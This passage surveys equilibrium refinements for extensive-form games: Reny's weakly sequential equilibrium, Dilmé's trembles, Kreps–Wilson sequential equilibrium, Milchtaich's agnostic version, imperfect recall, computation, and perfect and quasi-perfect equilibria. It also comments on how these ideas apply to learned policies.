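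The paper's remedy is to leave out unreached choices and describe only what players do and believe at the histories that play reaches. In Reny's game, the whole solution would be that player 1 stops because it expects player 2 to stop. This avoids assigning D1′ to anyone, but it allows too much. Without requiring that player 2 could have a reason to act as player 1 expects, it also allows a firm to stay out of a market for fear of a fight that would only hurt the incumbent. Reny's requirement rules out this outcome.

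### Small chances of an irrational player

Dilmé makes the idea of a "crazy" player precise using trembles over whole strategies. A tremble sets a small minimum probability with which a player must play each pure strategy. In the resulting perturbed game, a player may exceed a strategy's minimum only if that strategy is a best reply to what the other players do.

One can think of these minimums as the chances that a player is irrational. Before the game starts, an independent random draw for each player determines whether it is rational or a "behavioural type" that follows a fixed strategy regardless of its payoffs. Dilmé then lets the minimums shrink to zero and allows small changes to the payoffs that also shrink to zero. He calls a limit of Nash equilibria of such perturbed games a "sequential equilibrium in mixed strategies".

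His example uses a whole number n that grows without limit. The strategy (A1, D1′) has a minimum probability of 1/n, and every other pure strategy of either player has 1/n². The players choose as follows:

| Pure strategy | Probability |
|---|---|
| (D1, D1′) | 1 − 1/n − 2/n² |
| (D1, A1′) | 1/n² |
| (A1, D1′) | 1/n |
| (A1, A1′) | 1/n² |
| D2 | 1 − 1/n² |
| A2 | 1/n² |

If player 2 gets to move, it knows that player 1 has one of the two strategies beginning with A1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that player 1 would choose D1′ next is

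$$\frac{1/n}{1/n+1/n^2}=\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

The probability of A1′ is 1/(n + 1), so continuing is worth 3/(n + 1) to player 2. Stopping is worth 1, and is therefore optimal for n of at least 2. At n = 2 the chance of D1′ is exactly the 2/3 that player 2 needs. At n = 10 it is 10/11, and continuing is worth only 3/11. (At n = 2 the minimums for player 1 add up to 1.25, so the sequence should really start at n = 3. This makes no difference to the limit.)

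Player 1 gets 2 from stopping. Its best alternative, (A1, A1′), gives 1 if player 2 stops and 3 if player 2 continues, for an expected payoff of 1 + 2/n². This is less than 2 for every n ≥ 2, so a rational player 1 stops, and the outcome approaches D1 as n grows.

The result depends on which kind of irrationality is more common. If the types playing (A1, D1′) and (A1, A1′) are equally likely, player 2 gives A1′ a probability of 1/2, continuing is worth 1.5, and the equilibrium breaks down. For the equilibrium to hold, the harmful type must be at least twice as likely as the harmless one. Dilmé's definition requires only that some sequence of trembles support the outcome, so passing the test doesn't mean the outcome is likely. Failing is more informative, because it means no sufficiently small change of this kind would produce a nearby equilibrium.

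The example also illustrates Rubinstein's point if we exchange the probabilities of (D1, D1′) and (D1, A1′), so that the rational player 1 almost always has A1′ as its unused instruction. Nothing changes for player 2, because it moves only when player 1 has chosen A1, and the two strategies that begin with A1 have the same probabilities as before. So player 1's instruction can be sensible even though player 2 expects D1′.

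### Why the two definitions agree

Dilmé proves that sequential equilibria in mixed strategies have exactly the same outcomes as Reny's weakly sequential equilibria. The main step concerns a pure strategy $s_i$ that continues badly at some information set I that it allows. Let $s_i'$ be the same strategy with a better continuation from I onward, and let $\sigma_{-i}$ be the mixed strategies of the others. Changing to $s_i'$ raises player i's payoff by

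$$\Pr(I\mid s_i,\sigma_{-i})\,\bigl[u_i(s_i',\sigma_{-i}\mid I)-u_i(s_i,\sigma_{-i}\mid I)\bigr].$$

The bracket is positive by assumption. In the perturbed game, the others give every strategy some probability, so play has a positive probability of reaching every set that $s_i$ allows. A bad continuation at one of these sets therefore lowers the player's expected payoff, and $s_i$ cannot be a best reply. At a set that $s_i$ excludes, the first factor is zero, so a bad continuation doesn't change the expected payoff. Optimizing over whole strategies against opponents who might do anything therefore imposes only Reny's condition.

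The converse takes longer to prove because a weakly sequential equilibrium only has to be optimal in the limit. Dilmé works backward through each player's information sets and adjusts the payoffs slightly, so that the strategies are also exactly optimal on the way to the limit.

Selten's normal-form perfect equilibrium uses the same trembles over whole strategies but keeps the payoffs fixed. Reny had already shown that every outcome of such an equilibrium is also an outcome of a weakly sequential equilibrium. Dilmé shows that the two sets of outcomes are the same for generic payoffs, meaning all payoffs except a negligible set involving exact coincidences such as ties.

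A further result removes the need for irrational players. In 1973 John Harsanyi asked which equilibria could arise if each player's payoffs varied slightly in ways that only that player knew. Such equilibria are called purifiable. Every Nash equilibrium of a game with simultaneous moves is purifiable. In an extensive-form game where the payoffs at the endings vary, Dilmé finds that the purifiable equilibria are exactly his sequential equilibria in mixed strategies. The varying payoffs are nearly always close to the stated ones, but any given strategy has a tiny chance of being the player's best. A player 1 who chooses A1 and then D1′ may therefore be rational but have unusual payoffs.

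### Slips and types

The disagreement is about what the other players should infer when a player departs from its plan. Suppose that player 1 meant to stop but continued by accident, and that it makes such accidents independently at each move with probability ε. When player 2 sees A1, it should still expect A1′ with probability 1 − ε. Continuing is then worth 3(1 − ε), which is more than 1 for any small ε, so the equilibrium in which player 1 stops no longer holds. Under Dilmé's trembles, a departure means that player 1 was following some other complete strategy, which also determines its next move. Both accounts can make A1 equally rare, but only Dilmé's treats an error at the first move as evidence about the second.

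A departure may also be deliberate and sensible. *Rational Play in Extensive-Form Games* discusses a game, due to Andrés Perea, in which player 1 can end play with b or go on with a. After a, player 1 chooses c or d while player 2 chooses e, f or g. Backward induction considers this later part on its own, where g is always a bad choice for player 2. Once player 1 rules out g, it prefers c to d, and player 2's best choice against c is e. But a followed by c is worse for player 1 than b, whatever player 2 does. If player 1 chose a on purpose, it must therefore have been planning d, and player 2 should choose f. Both arguments predict that player 1 will choose b, but they disagree about what player 2 would do after a.

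None of these authors discusses neural networks, so applying the distinction to learned policies is an inference. Such a policy can depart from its usual play in at least two ways. One is a slip, which occurs when a policy that draws each action at random from its softmax probabilities happens to pick a very unlikely one. With the parameters fixed, the draws are independent, so an unlucky draw at one state is no evidence of how the policy will behave at the next.

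An observer who isn't sure what training produced is in a different position. The same parameters determine the policy's behaviour at every state, so a strange action may be evidence that the parameters are not what the observer thought. Suppose player 2 believes there is a 99% chance that player 1 runs a sound policy, which continues by accident once in a thousand games and would then choose A1′. There is a 1% chance that it runs a faulty one, which continues half the time and then always chooses D1′. After A1, the probability of the faulty policy rises to

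$$\frac{0.01\times0.5}{0.01\times0.5+0.99\times0.001}\approx0.83.$$

This is above 2/3, so player 2 should stop. If the initial chance of a faulty policy is only 0.1%, the chance after A1 is about 1/3, and player 2 should continue. These numbers are invented, but they show that even a slight doubt about the policy can outweigh the possibility of a slip when slips are rare.

Errors from training therefore seem better modeled as types, and errors from sampling as slips. Shared parameters do not guarantee that errors at different states occur together, though. A policy could be wrong about whether to continue and still be reliable at the last move, where one action yields 3 and the other yields nothing. How strongly the errors are related depends on the particular policy and has to be measured.

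### What people believe after a departure

Wang (2015), in *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games*, asked human players what they believed after such a departure. A centipede game is one in which two players take turns deciding whether to end the game or pass. Wang's had three decisions, with A's payoff listed first:

```
A --In--> B --In--> A --In--> (25, 45)
|         |         |
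Out       Out       Out
|         |         |
(20, 10)  (10, 40)  (40, 30)
```

At the last decision, A gets 40 from Out and 25 from In. B should therefore expect Out there and take 40 at its own move rather than 30, and A should leave at the start with 20. Leaving at the start prevents A from reaching its last decision, as stopping does for player 1 in Reny's game. B does better by choosing In only if it thinks A would choose In at the end with probability above 2/3, even though A would get 15 points less from In than from Out.

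Wang ran ten sessions with 120 undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. Half the sessions used the game above, and half used a version with the same belief cutoffs in which the two payoffs always added up to 50. Each participant kept one role for 15 rounds and played with randomly chosen partners, which gave 450 games in each version. Participants entered their choices for every stage in advance. A then predicted B's choice, and B divided 100 percentage points among six combinations of A's strategy and A's prediction. If A had chosen In at the start, B learned this and made a second forecast over the four remaining combinations. More accurate forecasts earned more money.

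Players mostly acted in line with their own stated beliefs, at a rate below 100% but not significantly below 80%. But after A had departed from backward induction, far fewer second movers believed that A was rational and that A thought B was rational too. This belief was less common in the constant-sum version (p = 0.0906), though the paper's conclusion describes the difference between the versions as not significant.

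The low frequency is partly due to how strict Wang's measure is. B counted as believing in A's rationality only if B put all 100 points on one combination, in which A would choose Out at the end and had predicted that B would choose In. Someone who was certain that A would choose Out but unsure about A's prediction did not qualify. The experiment is therefore evidence that people lose certainty about a player who departs, as Reny thinks they may, but much weaker evidence that they expect self-harming play. Participants had also entered A's moves deliberately in advance, so the experiment didn't test how people respond to a departure they regard as an accident.

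Wang (2023), in the published version of *Belief and higher-order belief in the centipede games*, suggests that some players care about the combined payoff, which grows from 30 to 70 in the first version. Healy (2024), in *Epistemic Experiments*, measured preferences directly by asking participants how they valued each possible division of the money. In a centipede game with steeply growing payoffs, a sizeable fraction of participants preferred to let the other player take the larger amount at the next move. Selfish players passed early because they correctly expected to meet such people. When Healy flattened the payoffs, there were fewer altruists and selfish players took the money at once.

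Healy's results suggest that a departure often reveals a player with different aims, whose reasoning may still be perfectly sound. This is closer to the version of Dilmé's result with varying payoffs than to the one with irrational types. A second mover's expectations should therefore depend on which unusual preferences are common. Altruists in a centipede game pass because passing helps the other player, whereas D1′ in Reny's game leaves both players with nothing.

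### What the exemption lets through

When player 1 stops in Reny's game, each player gets 2, although both could have had 3. This happens because player 2 expects player 1 to choose 0 for both players over 3 for both at the last move. It seems strange for a theory of rational play to allow an outcome that depends on this expectation.

Rubinstein's reading weakens the objection. Player 1 may intend to choose A1′ and still stop, because player 2 cannot see that intention. This can happen even when every player is rational, as long as player 2 suspects that anyone who continues is irrational. Such mistrust can keep real people stuck in poor outcomes.

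But the suspicion is hard to justify in this game. By continuing, player 1 gives up a certain payoff of 2. If it then chose D1′, it would get at most 1 whatever player 2 did, so it can gain from continuing only if it then chooses A1′. Player 2 knows only that player 1 continued, and the simplest explanation is that player 1 expected player 2 to continue as well.

Reny proposed a range of restrictions on what players may believe about a deviator. The weakest is that deviators maximize their expected utility. This alone eliminates D1 here, because no such player would choose A1 and then D1′. The strongest produces the backward-induction outcomes in generic games where players see every earlier move. Reny's basic definition is therefore best treated as a minimum, to which one can add whatever one knows about the likely deviators. He also uses an example with hidden moves to argue that equilibrium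 play without empty threats does not lead to full sequential rationality, so the stronger requirement needs a separate argument.

In Dilmé's perturbed game, player 1 would not solve the problem by changing its unused instruction to A1′ and showing the strategy to player 2. Player 2 could accept that the rational player 1 has the strategy (D1, A1′) and still, on seeing A1, conclude that it is facing an irrational type to which the strategy doesn't apply. Player 1 would do better to announce (A1, A1′). Player 2 would then expect player 1 to continue, and would no longer treat A1 as evidence that something had gone wrong.

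## Sequential equilibrium and the view that every state must be covered

Reny leaves t open because player 2 may suspect that a player who has departed from its plan will choose badly later. The stricter view fixes t at 1, which requires player 1 to choose well at its second move even when its own plan never leads there. This requirement changes the outcome in Reny's game.

### Threats and subgames

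The requirement goes back to Reinhard Selten's work on threats that a player would have no reason to carry out, such as the incumbent's threat to fight in the entry game. His first remedy, from 1965, was to require an equilibrium in every subgame. A subgame begins at a single history and includes everything that can follow it. It cannot contain only part of an information set, so anyone who moves in it must know that play has entered it. The incumbent's decision is itself a subgame, and fighting is not an equilibrium there.

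Reny's game has three subgames, one beginning at each decision. The last contains only player 1's second move, so subgame perfection already requires A1′ there, even if player 1 plans to stop at the start. Whenever players see all earlier moves, every decision begins a subgame, so subgame perfection covers every state.

Subgame perfection can fail to rule out an empty threat when some moves are hidden. Suppose the firm can enter with either of two products, the payoffs stay the same, and the incumbent can't see which product it faces. The incumbent's information set now contains two histories, and neither can begin a subgame because the incumbent doesn't know which one has occurred. The only subgame is the whole game, so staying out for fear of a fight is subgame perfect again, even though fighting would hurt the incumbent whichever product the firm had chosen.

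In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), Selten acknowledged that his first definition of perfect equilibrium left difficulties in unreached parts of a game. He renamed that concept "subgame perfect" and proposed a stricter one based on players making mistakes with small probability.

The incumbent should acquiesce to either product, so it doesn't need to know which one it faces. Usually, though, the best action depends on what has happened so far. Milchtaich (2023) explains in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality* that one can then judge an action only relative to beliefs about that history. If play was never supposed to reach the information set, Bayes' rule doesn't supply those beliefs.

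### The definition

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, made the beliefs part of the solution. A sequential equilibrium is an assessment (β, μ) that meets two conditions. The first is sequential rationality at every information set: each decision must be "part of an optimal strategy for the remainder of the game". In the notation used for Reny's condition,

$$u_i(\beta,\mu\mid I)\ \ge\ u_i(\beta_i',\beta_{-i},\mu\mid I)$$

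for every player i, every information set I of that player and every alternative strategy $\beta_i'$. Reny's condition is the same inequality, imposed only where $x_i(I)$ is positive.

The second condition is consistency. A behaviour strategy is fully mixed if it gives every action positive probability. When all players use such strategies, play can reach every information set, and Bayes' rule gives a belief at each one. An assessment is consistent if there is a sequence of fully mixed profiles $\beta^1,\beta^2,\dots$ converging to β whose beliefs

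$$\mu^\ell(h)=\frac{\omega(h\mid\beta^\ell)}{\sum_{h'\in I}\omega(h'\mid\beta^\ell)}$$

converge to μ.

In the two-product game, suppose the firm plans to stay out but enters by mistake with the first product with probability ε and with the second with probability 3ε. After seeing entry, the incumbent assigns probability 1/4 to the first product, however small ε is. If the mistake probabilities are ε and ε² instead, that probability approaches 1 as ε shrinks. Any belief is consistent here, because consistency restricts only how beliefs about different events relate to each other.

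Milchtaich has an example in which it does restrict them. Four players are each supposed to choose R, and a fifth learns only how many of them chose L. If two did, the fifth player must assign a probability $p_{ij}$ to each pair i and j. When the four make mistakes independently, these probabilities satisfy

$$p_{12}p_{34}=p_{13}p_{24}=p_{14}p_{23}.$$

So the fifth player may be certain that players 1 and 2 chose L, or may consider all six pairs equally likely. But it can't divide its belief equally between the pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4}, because the first product would then be 1/4 and the others zero.

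Few people find this condition transparent. Cao and Dang (2025), in *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium with Local Sequential Rationality and Its Computation*, report that Kreps and Wilson themselves were dissatisfied with it, and that Kreps later thought it hid many difficulties. A looser alternative, perfect Bayesian equilibrium, still requires optimal play at every information set, but beliefs need only follow Bayes' rule where it applies and be reasonable elsewhere. Authors differ about what counts as reasonable, and Milchtaich calls the notion "somewhat nebulous".

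Kreps and Wilson's definition also applies only to finite games. If a player can choose any number between 0 and 1, no strategy can give every choice positive probability. Myerson and Reny, in *Sequential Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games with Infinite Sets of Types and Actions*, extend the definition by requiring approximately optimal play on larger and larger finite collections of observable events. In continuous games, an event of probability zero can also occur without anyone departing from a strategy. If chance draws a number from that interval, each particular number has probability zero, so seeing one is no evidence of a departure. A policy that reads continuous sensor measurements may observe such events at almost every step.

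### Checking one decision at a time

Sequential rationality requires a player's strategy to be at least as good as every alternative from each information set onward, including alternatives that change several later decisions. Cao and Dang prove that a consistent assessment can be checked one information set at a time. It is a sequential equilibrium exactly when no player gives positive probability to an action that is worse than another action at the same information set, with all other decisions held fixed.

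The proof works backward. At a player's last information sets there are no later decisions to change, so the two tests agree. Now take an earlier set I, and suppose the player already continues optimally from every later one. The value of action a at I can be written as

$$v(I,a)=r(I,a)+\sum_J \Pr(J\mid I,a)\,v(J),$$

where J runs over the sets at which the player might move next, v(J) is its expected payoff from J onward, and r(I, a) is the contribution of endings that come before it moves again. Each v(J) is already as high as it can be. The player can therefore improve only by changing its action at I, and the one-set test would detect that.

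The argument fails without consistency, which makes the beliefs at J agree with those at I. Suppose another player has secretly chosen heads or tails. You can leave for a payoff of 1, or stay and guess, for a payoff of 3 if you are correct and 0 otherwise. You learn nothing between the two decisions, but your stated beliefs are "heads" at the first and "tails" at the second. The strategy of leaving, with "tails" as the guess if you stay, passes the check at each decision taken alone. But under your beliefs at the first decision, staying and guessing heads would give you an expected payoff of 3.

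This simple test can be used because the requirement applies everywhere. For example, the test rejects D1′ at player 1's second move, while a one-at-a-time check of Nash equilibrium accepts it. The analyst also doesn't need an auxiliary strategy, since a sequential equilibrium already specifies the best continuation at excluded sets.

### What the extra requirement does in Reny's game

Each information set in Reny's game contains one history, so beliefs don't matter, and the requirement gives the same result as reasoning backward from the last move. Player 1 must choose A1′ at the last move, so player 2 must choose A2, and player 1 must choose A1 at the start.

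Both players end up with 3 instead of 2. The only addition to Reny's condition is one inequality, at a set that player 1's plan to stop would have excluded. That set is on path in the resulting equilibrium. This shows a problem with exempting excluded sets in advance. The player's earlier choices determine which sets the plan excludes, and whether those choices were right may depend on what would happen at those sets.

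The case for covering every state builds on this dependence. Player 1 can justify stopping only by comparing it with continuing, and the value of continuing depends on player 2's response, which depends on t. An equilibrium in which a player stops must therefore specify t, even though nobody will observe it. The sequence form can leave t unspecified because it evaluates a plan against given plans of the other players, whether or not those players would have reason to carry them out.

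This shows that somebody must have an expectation about t, but not that the expectation must be A1′. Reny's objection about deviators still applies to the second claim. To justify that claim, the defender of sequential equilibrium needs to explain why player 1 might have reached its second move.

### Independent mistakes

One such account is that players make small mistakes independently at each information set. Dilmé (2024) uses such mistakes in *Sequentially Stable Outcomes* to characterize the outcomes of sequential equilibria. A tremble sets a minimum probability for every action at every information set. A player may choose an action with more than its minimum probability only if its expected payoff is within ε of the best available, given that play has reached that information set. An outcome belongs to a sequential equilibrium exactly when it is a limit of such play for some sequence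 in which both the trembles and ε shrink to zero.

Take Reny's game with a minimum of 1/10 for every action. At its second move player 1 chooses A1′ with probability 0.9, so continuing is worth 2.7 to player 2. Player 2 then continues with probability 0.9, and continuing at the start is worth

$$0.1\times1+0.9\times2.7=2.53$$

to player 1, against 2 for stopping. Smaller trembles bring this closer to 3.

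If ε is zero throughout, the limits are the outcomes of Selten's perfect equilibria. Allowing a small ε makes the condition weaker and easier to use, and Kreps and Wilson thought it "vastly easier" to verify that an equilibrium is sequential than that it is perfect. Pimienta and Shen report in *On the Equivalence between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium* that the two concepts coincide in generic games, so the difference seldom matters.

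Dilmé also cites a similar 1994 result by Lawrence Blume and William Zame, which represents sequential equilibria as limits of Nash equilibria in games with slightly altered actions and payoffs. In those games every state has some chance of being reached, so players must choose well at all of them to maximize their payoffs.

Dilmé's characterization of weakly sequential equilibria is similar, except that its trembles apply to complete strategies instead of single actions. The choice between Reny's condition and Kreps and Wilson's can therefore depend on the factual question of whether a player departs from its plan through separate slips or because it is following another strategy.

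### How much freedom the beliefs retain

Covering every state constrains play less when beliefs can vary. In a game that Milchtaich uses, player 1 can stay out or choose L or R. If player 1 doesn't stay out, player 2 chooses l or r without seeing which of the two player 1 chose. The payoffs, with player 1's first, are:

| Player 1's choice | Player 2 chooses l | Player 2 chooses r |
|---|---|---|
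| L | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| R | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Out | α, 2 | α, 2 |

Let α be 1. If player 1 chooses L and player 2 chooses l, player 1 gets 2, and neither player has a reason to change. But player 1 can also stay out because player 2 would choose r, which is optimal if player 2 believes that L has probability at most 1/2. That belief is consistent because play never reaches player 2. Both outcomes are sequential equilibria, but the second depends on a belief that play will never confirm or contradict.

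Milchtaich objects that theorists choose such beliefs much as they choose strategies, but without having to justify them in the same way. An equilibrium is supposed to be a convention that players have reason to keep to, and a belief about something that never happens isn't a convention in that sense.

The beer–quiche game, a standard example from Cho and Kreps, shows how the trembles can be chosen to produce a desired belief. Player 1 is strong or weak and orders beer or quiche. Player 2 sees the order but not the type, and then fights or runs. Dilmé supports an outcome in which both types order quiche by letting the weak type order beer by mistake with probability 1/(n + 1) and the strong type with probability 1/(n + 1)². As n grows, player 2 becomes certain that anyone who orders beer is weak, and fights. Sequential equilibrium allows this belief even if weak types are not in fact more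 likely to order beer.

Milchtaich's alternative, agnostic sequential equilibrium, requires a player's choice at an information set to be optimal under every explanation of how play got there that includes no unnecessary departures. It doesn't select a belief system. Milchtaich proves that a strategy profile meets this requirement exactly when it is a sequential equilibrium with every consistent belief system.

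Reny's game has the same answer as before, because only one belief is possible at each information set. In the two-product entry game, the incumbent must acquiesce, because acquiescing is better under every belief. But in the game with α above 2, no agnostic equilibrium exists. Player 1 must stay out, because no other choice can give it more than 2. Player 2 would then need a single choice that is best after both L and R, and no such choice exists.

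To restore existence, Milchtaich allows a solution to leave some actions unspecified. In that last game, the solution has player 1 stay out and specifies no action for player 2. An attempt to make the demand for coverage stricter has thus brought back blank entries, though in different places. The sequence form leaves a blank where the player's own plan rules a state out, whereas Milchtaich leaves one where the plan allows the state but there isn't enough information to determine the best action.

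### Beliefs that no single conjecture explains

Kreps and Wilson claimed that any consistent belief could be explained by some alternative conjecture about the strategies the other players had been using. Kreps and Ramey gave a counterexample in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* (1987). They also found that where such a conjecture exists, it can contradict the assumption that everyone will follow the equilibrium strategies from then on.

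Milchtaich works through an example of theirs in which chance decides whether three players move in the order 1, 2, 3 or 3, 2, 1. None of them learns the order. Players 1 and 3 can each quit or proceed, and in every Nash equilibrium both quit, so player 2 never moves. Player 2's strategy still matters because it must deter both of them from proceeding.

Player 2 has three actions: L, R, and passing the move to the last player. In equilibrium, L and R can each have probability at most 1/3, so player 2 must pass at least a third of the time. Passing is optimal only if player 2 gives each order a probability between 1/3 and 2/3.

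Suppose player 2 gets to move. Either player 1 moved first and proceeded, or player 3 did. Player 2 can consider both possible under a single conjecture only if it thinks that both players proceed with positive probability. But when player 2 calculates the value of passing the move on, it assumes that the remaining player will certainly quit. No single pair of strategies for players 1 and 3 fits both the belief about the past and the expectation about the future.

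A mixture of two conjectures does fit. In one, player 1 departed and player 3 will quit as planned; in the other, player 3 departed and player 1 will quit as planned. Kreps and Ramey point out that such a mixture makes the opponents' strategies correlated. They add that once one accepts this correlation, other forms may seem just as reasonable, including some that sequential equilibrium forbids. This strengthens Reny's position somewhat, because the assumption of independent mistakes also excludes correlation between a player's errors at successive moves.

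The contradiction appears only if mistakes have probability exactly zero. Suppose players 1 and 3 each proceed by mistake one time in a thousand. When player 2 gets to move, it can coherently consider the two orders equally likely and expect the remaining player to quit with probability 0.999. A learned policy whose softmax layer gives every action some probability can also make such mistakes, so Kreps and Ramey's example is a weaker objection to using sequential equilibrium for such policies than for players who never err.

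### Players that forget

The definition assumes perfect recall, and without that assumption it can fail even at states on path. *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall* (Halpern and Pass, 2022) begins with two examples by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. In the first, nature moves left or right with equal probability. The agent sees the move and either stops for a payoff of 2 or continues. If it continues, it forgets nature's move and must choose L or R.

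| Nature's move | Stop | Continue, then L | Continue, then R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 3 | −6 |
| Right | 2 | −2 | 4 |

At the start, the agent's best strategy is to stop if nature moves left, and to continue and choose R if nature moves right, which earns 3 on average. But once nature has moved left, the agent would rather continue and choose L, which earns 3 instead of 2. It can't plan L after left and R after right, because it won't remember nature's move when it chooses between them. If it planned L instead, it would want to switch to R after nature moved right. No strategy is optimal at both points, so the game has no sequential equilibrium.

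With imperfect recall, the full requirement rejects even the best strategy in this example, while checking one decision at a time accepts a worse one. The worse strategy is to continue and choose L after left but stop after right, which earns 2.5 on average. No single change improves it. If the agent changed only its first decision after right, it would go on to choose L and get −2.

The second example is an absentminded driver who should leave a highway at the second exit but can't tell the two exits apart. Leaving at the first gives 0, leaving at the second gives 4, and driving past both gives 1. The best plan the driver can make before setting out is to leave with probability 1/3 at each exit, for an expected payoff of 4/3.

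With that strategy, the driver always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second two times in three. One natural way to assign beliefs gives the two intersections probabilities of 3/5 and 2/5. A driver at an intersection who holds these beliefs and reconsiders the whole strategy would want to exit with probability 2/3. Changing only the current action doesn't help, since exiting and continuing are both worth 1.6.

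Halpern and Pass avoid the problem by having players commit to a strategy before the game begins. The strategy should remain optimal even at states that play never reaches, but only compared with strategies that a forgetful player could carry out. An agent who will forget nature's move therefore cannot plan to continue and then choose L after one move and R after the other. With perfect recall, their definition agrees with Kreps and Wilson's.

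Halpern and Pass argue that perfect recall is unrealistic because ordinary people forget too much. Their example is bridge players who no longer remember the full bidding. The same concern applies to a policy that acts only on its latest observation or a limited number of recent ones. It may receive the same input in two situations that call for different actions, and it may receive the same input twice in one game, as the absent-minded driver does.

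Such a policy can't revise its strategy during play while its parameters stay fixed, so the committed version seems the more suitable standard. We can still ask it to behave well everywhere, but we have to account for the fact that changing its behaviour in one state also changes it in every state the policy can't distinguish from that one. So finding states where another action would have been better doesn't by itself show that a better policy with the same memory exists.

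### Computing the full assessment

Kreps and Wilson define sequential equilibrium without explaining how to find the sequence of fully mixed strategies that consistency requires. The usual procedure is to compute the Nash equilibria, look for consistent beliefs for each one, and then check for optimal play. This quickly becomes impractical, and Cao and Dang know of very few methods that compute sequential equilibria directly.

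Their own method builds the sequence as it goes along. It sets a minimum probability ε for mistakes and a tolerance γ, so that at each information set a player may intentionally choose only actions within γ of the best. First ε shrinks to zero, then γ. For numerical work, they start with an easier game that has a single known solution and in which each player solves a separate, well-behaved optimization problem at each information set. They then gradually change this game into the original and follow the solution along a smooth path.

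In one small game with an exact probability of 2/7, or about 0.285714, their method gave 0.285710, while the game theory package Gambit gave 0.284830. They also tested two versions of the method on random games, with ten games of each size. The faster version's average times on some of the larger games were:

| Players | Information sets | Actions at each set | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 2 | 11 minutes |
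| 3 | 4 | 2 or 25 | 3 minutes |
| 3 | 32 | 2 | 4 minutes |
| 7 | 16 | 2 to 5 | 37 minutes |

The time varied widely between games of the same size. For seven players, it ranged from under 10 minutes to more than two hours on a machine with two server processors and 512 gigabytes of memory. Cao and Dang also note that following a path of this kind is PSPACE-complete, so computer scientists believe no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

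Poker programs based on the sequence form handled millions of information sets. Those games had two players with opposed interests, while Cao and Dang's random games allowed any mixture of interests and up to seven players, so the sizes aren't directly comparable. Still, 128 information sets is very few compared with the situations a trained policy can meet, so this method cannot supply a complete sequential equilibrium to check such a policy against.

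## Refinements built on small mistakes

Kreps and Wilson use small mistakes only to justify beliefs, so each decision has to be optimal only against players who follow their strategies exactly. Stricter refinements keep the mistakes in place while the players choose. Every action then has a positive probability, so Bayes' rule determines the beliefs at every decision point, and a player that maximizes its payoff has a reason to choose well at each one. The refined equilibrium is the limit as the probability of mistakes goes to zero.

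Refinements built on small mistakes require the analyst to decide who makes mistakes and how likely one mistake is compared with another, instead of choosing beliefs for unreached states.

### Whose mistakes count

Selten's perfect equilibrium of 1975 starts from a perturbed game. Marchesi and Gatti (2021), in *Trembling-Hand Perfection and Correlation in Sequential Games*, describe such a game by a function η that gives each action a minimum probability:

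$$\beta(a\mid I)\ge\eta(a)>0,\qquad \sum_{a\in A(I)}\eta(a)<1.$$

A strategy profile is a perfect equilibrium if it is a limit of Nash equilibria of perturbed games for at least one sequence of minimum action probabilities that shrinks to zero. The minimums also apply to a player's own later moves, so each player takes its own possible later mistakes into account when choosing a move.

Eric van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium of 1984 removes that last feature. A player allows for the others' past and future mistakes but assumes that it will make no more of its own, even if it has just made one. Farina and Sandholm, in *Equilibrium Refinement for the Age of Machines*, define it for two players as follows. Both players use fully mixed strategies. At each information set, a player's continuation names one action there and one at each of that player's later information sets. If the player gives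 every action in a continuation probability at least ε, that continuation must be at least as good as every other. A quasi-perfect equilibrium is a limit of such strategy profiles as ε goes to zero.

In Reny's game both players continue under either definition, but the value of continuing at the first move differs. Suppose every action must have a probability of at least 1/10. If player 1 allows for its own slip at the last move, continuing is worth 2.53 to it. Under quasi-perfection player 1 expects to choose A1′ for certain, so continuing is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.8. Player 2 still allows for player 1's slip, so its calculation doesn't change.

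Jean-François Mertens devised a voting game in which the difference changes the answer. Two players must elect one of themselves to do an effortless task. If the elected player performs it correctly, both get 1, and otherwise both get 0. The vote is secret. If each player votes for itself, a random draw picks one of them, who doesn't learn how it was elected. If each votes for the other, an outsider does the task and never fails. Player 1's expected payoffs are:

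| Player 2's strategy | Player 1 votes for itself and would perform correctly | Player 1 votes for player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for itself, would perform correctly | 1 | 1 |
| Votes for itself, would perform incorrectly | 1/2 | 0 |
| Votes for player 1 | 1 | 1 |

Voting for the other player is weakly dominated, because it is never better than voting for yourself and performing correctly, and is sometimes worse. Yet in every perfect equilibrium at least one player does it. Suppose player 1 would get the task wrong 2% of the time and player 2 would get it wrong 1% of the time, and player 2 votes for itself. Player 1 then expects 0.985 from voting for itself and 0.99 from voting for player 2. Player 1 still prefers to vote for player 2 if both error rates shrink in proportion. In the only quasi-perfect equilibrium, both players vote for themselves and would perform the task correctly.

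Player 1's only reason to vote for player 2 is that player 1 might slip in its own performance decision, which the vote rules out. Mertens concluded that quasi-perfection is the better concept because it never selects a dominated strategy. His argument is reasonable for players who control what they do later. But if the slips are real, voting for the steadier player is sensible, and the vote is dominated only when we compare strategies that the player carries out perfectly. Quasi-perfection therefore suits a policy that always takes its most probable action. A policy that samples its actions from a softmax layer does slip, so Selten's account seems closer to its situation, although it would be better to use the policy's actual error rates than a limit in which they disappear.

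*The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* (Etessami, 2014) notes that extensive-form perfect equilibrium and quasi-perfect equilibrium both imply sequential equilibrium, but neither implies the other. In Mertens's game, no equilibrium satisfies both.

### How a tremble fills a blank

The sequence form leaves a blank wherever a plan's weights give 0/0. A perturbed sequence form prevents this by requiring every sequence to have some positive weight. For perfect equilibrium the requirement is relative to the parent sequence, and for quasi-perfect equilibrium Miltersen and Sørensen use an absolute minimum that depends on |σ|, the number of actions in the sequence:

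$$x(\sigma_I a)\ge\epsilon\,x(\sigma_I)\qquad\text{or}\qquad x(\sigma)\ge\epsilon^{|\sigma|}.$$

One solves the perturbed game, divides each weight by its parent's to get a probability, and then lets ε go to zero.

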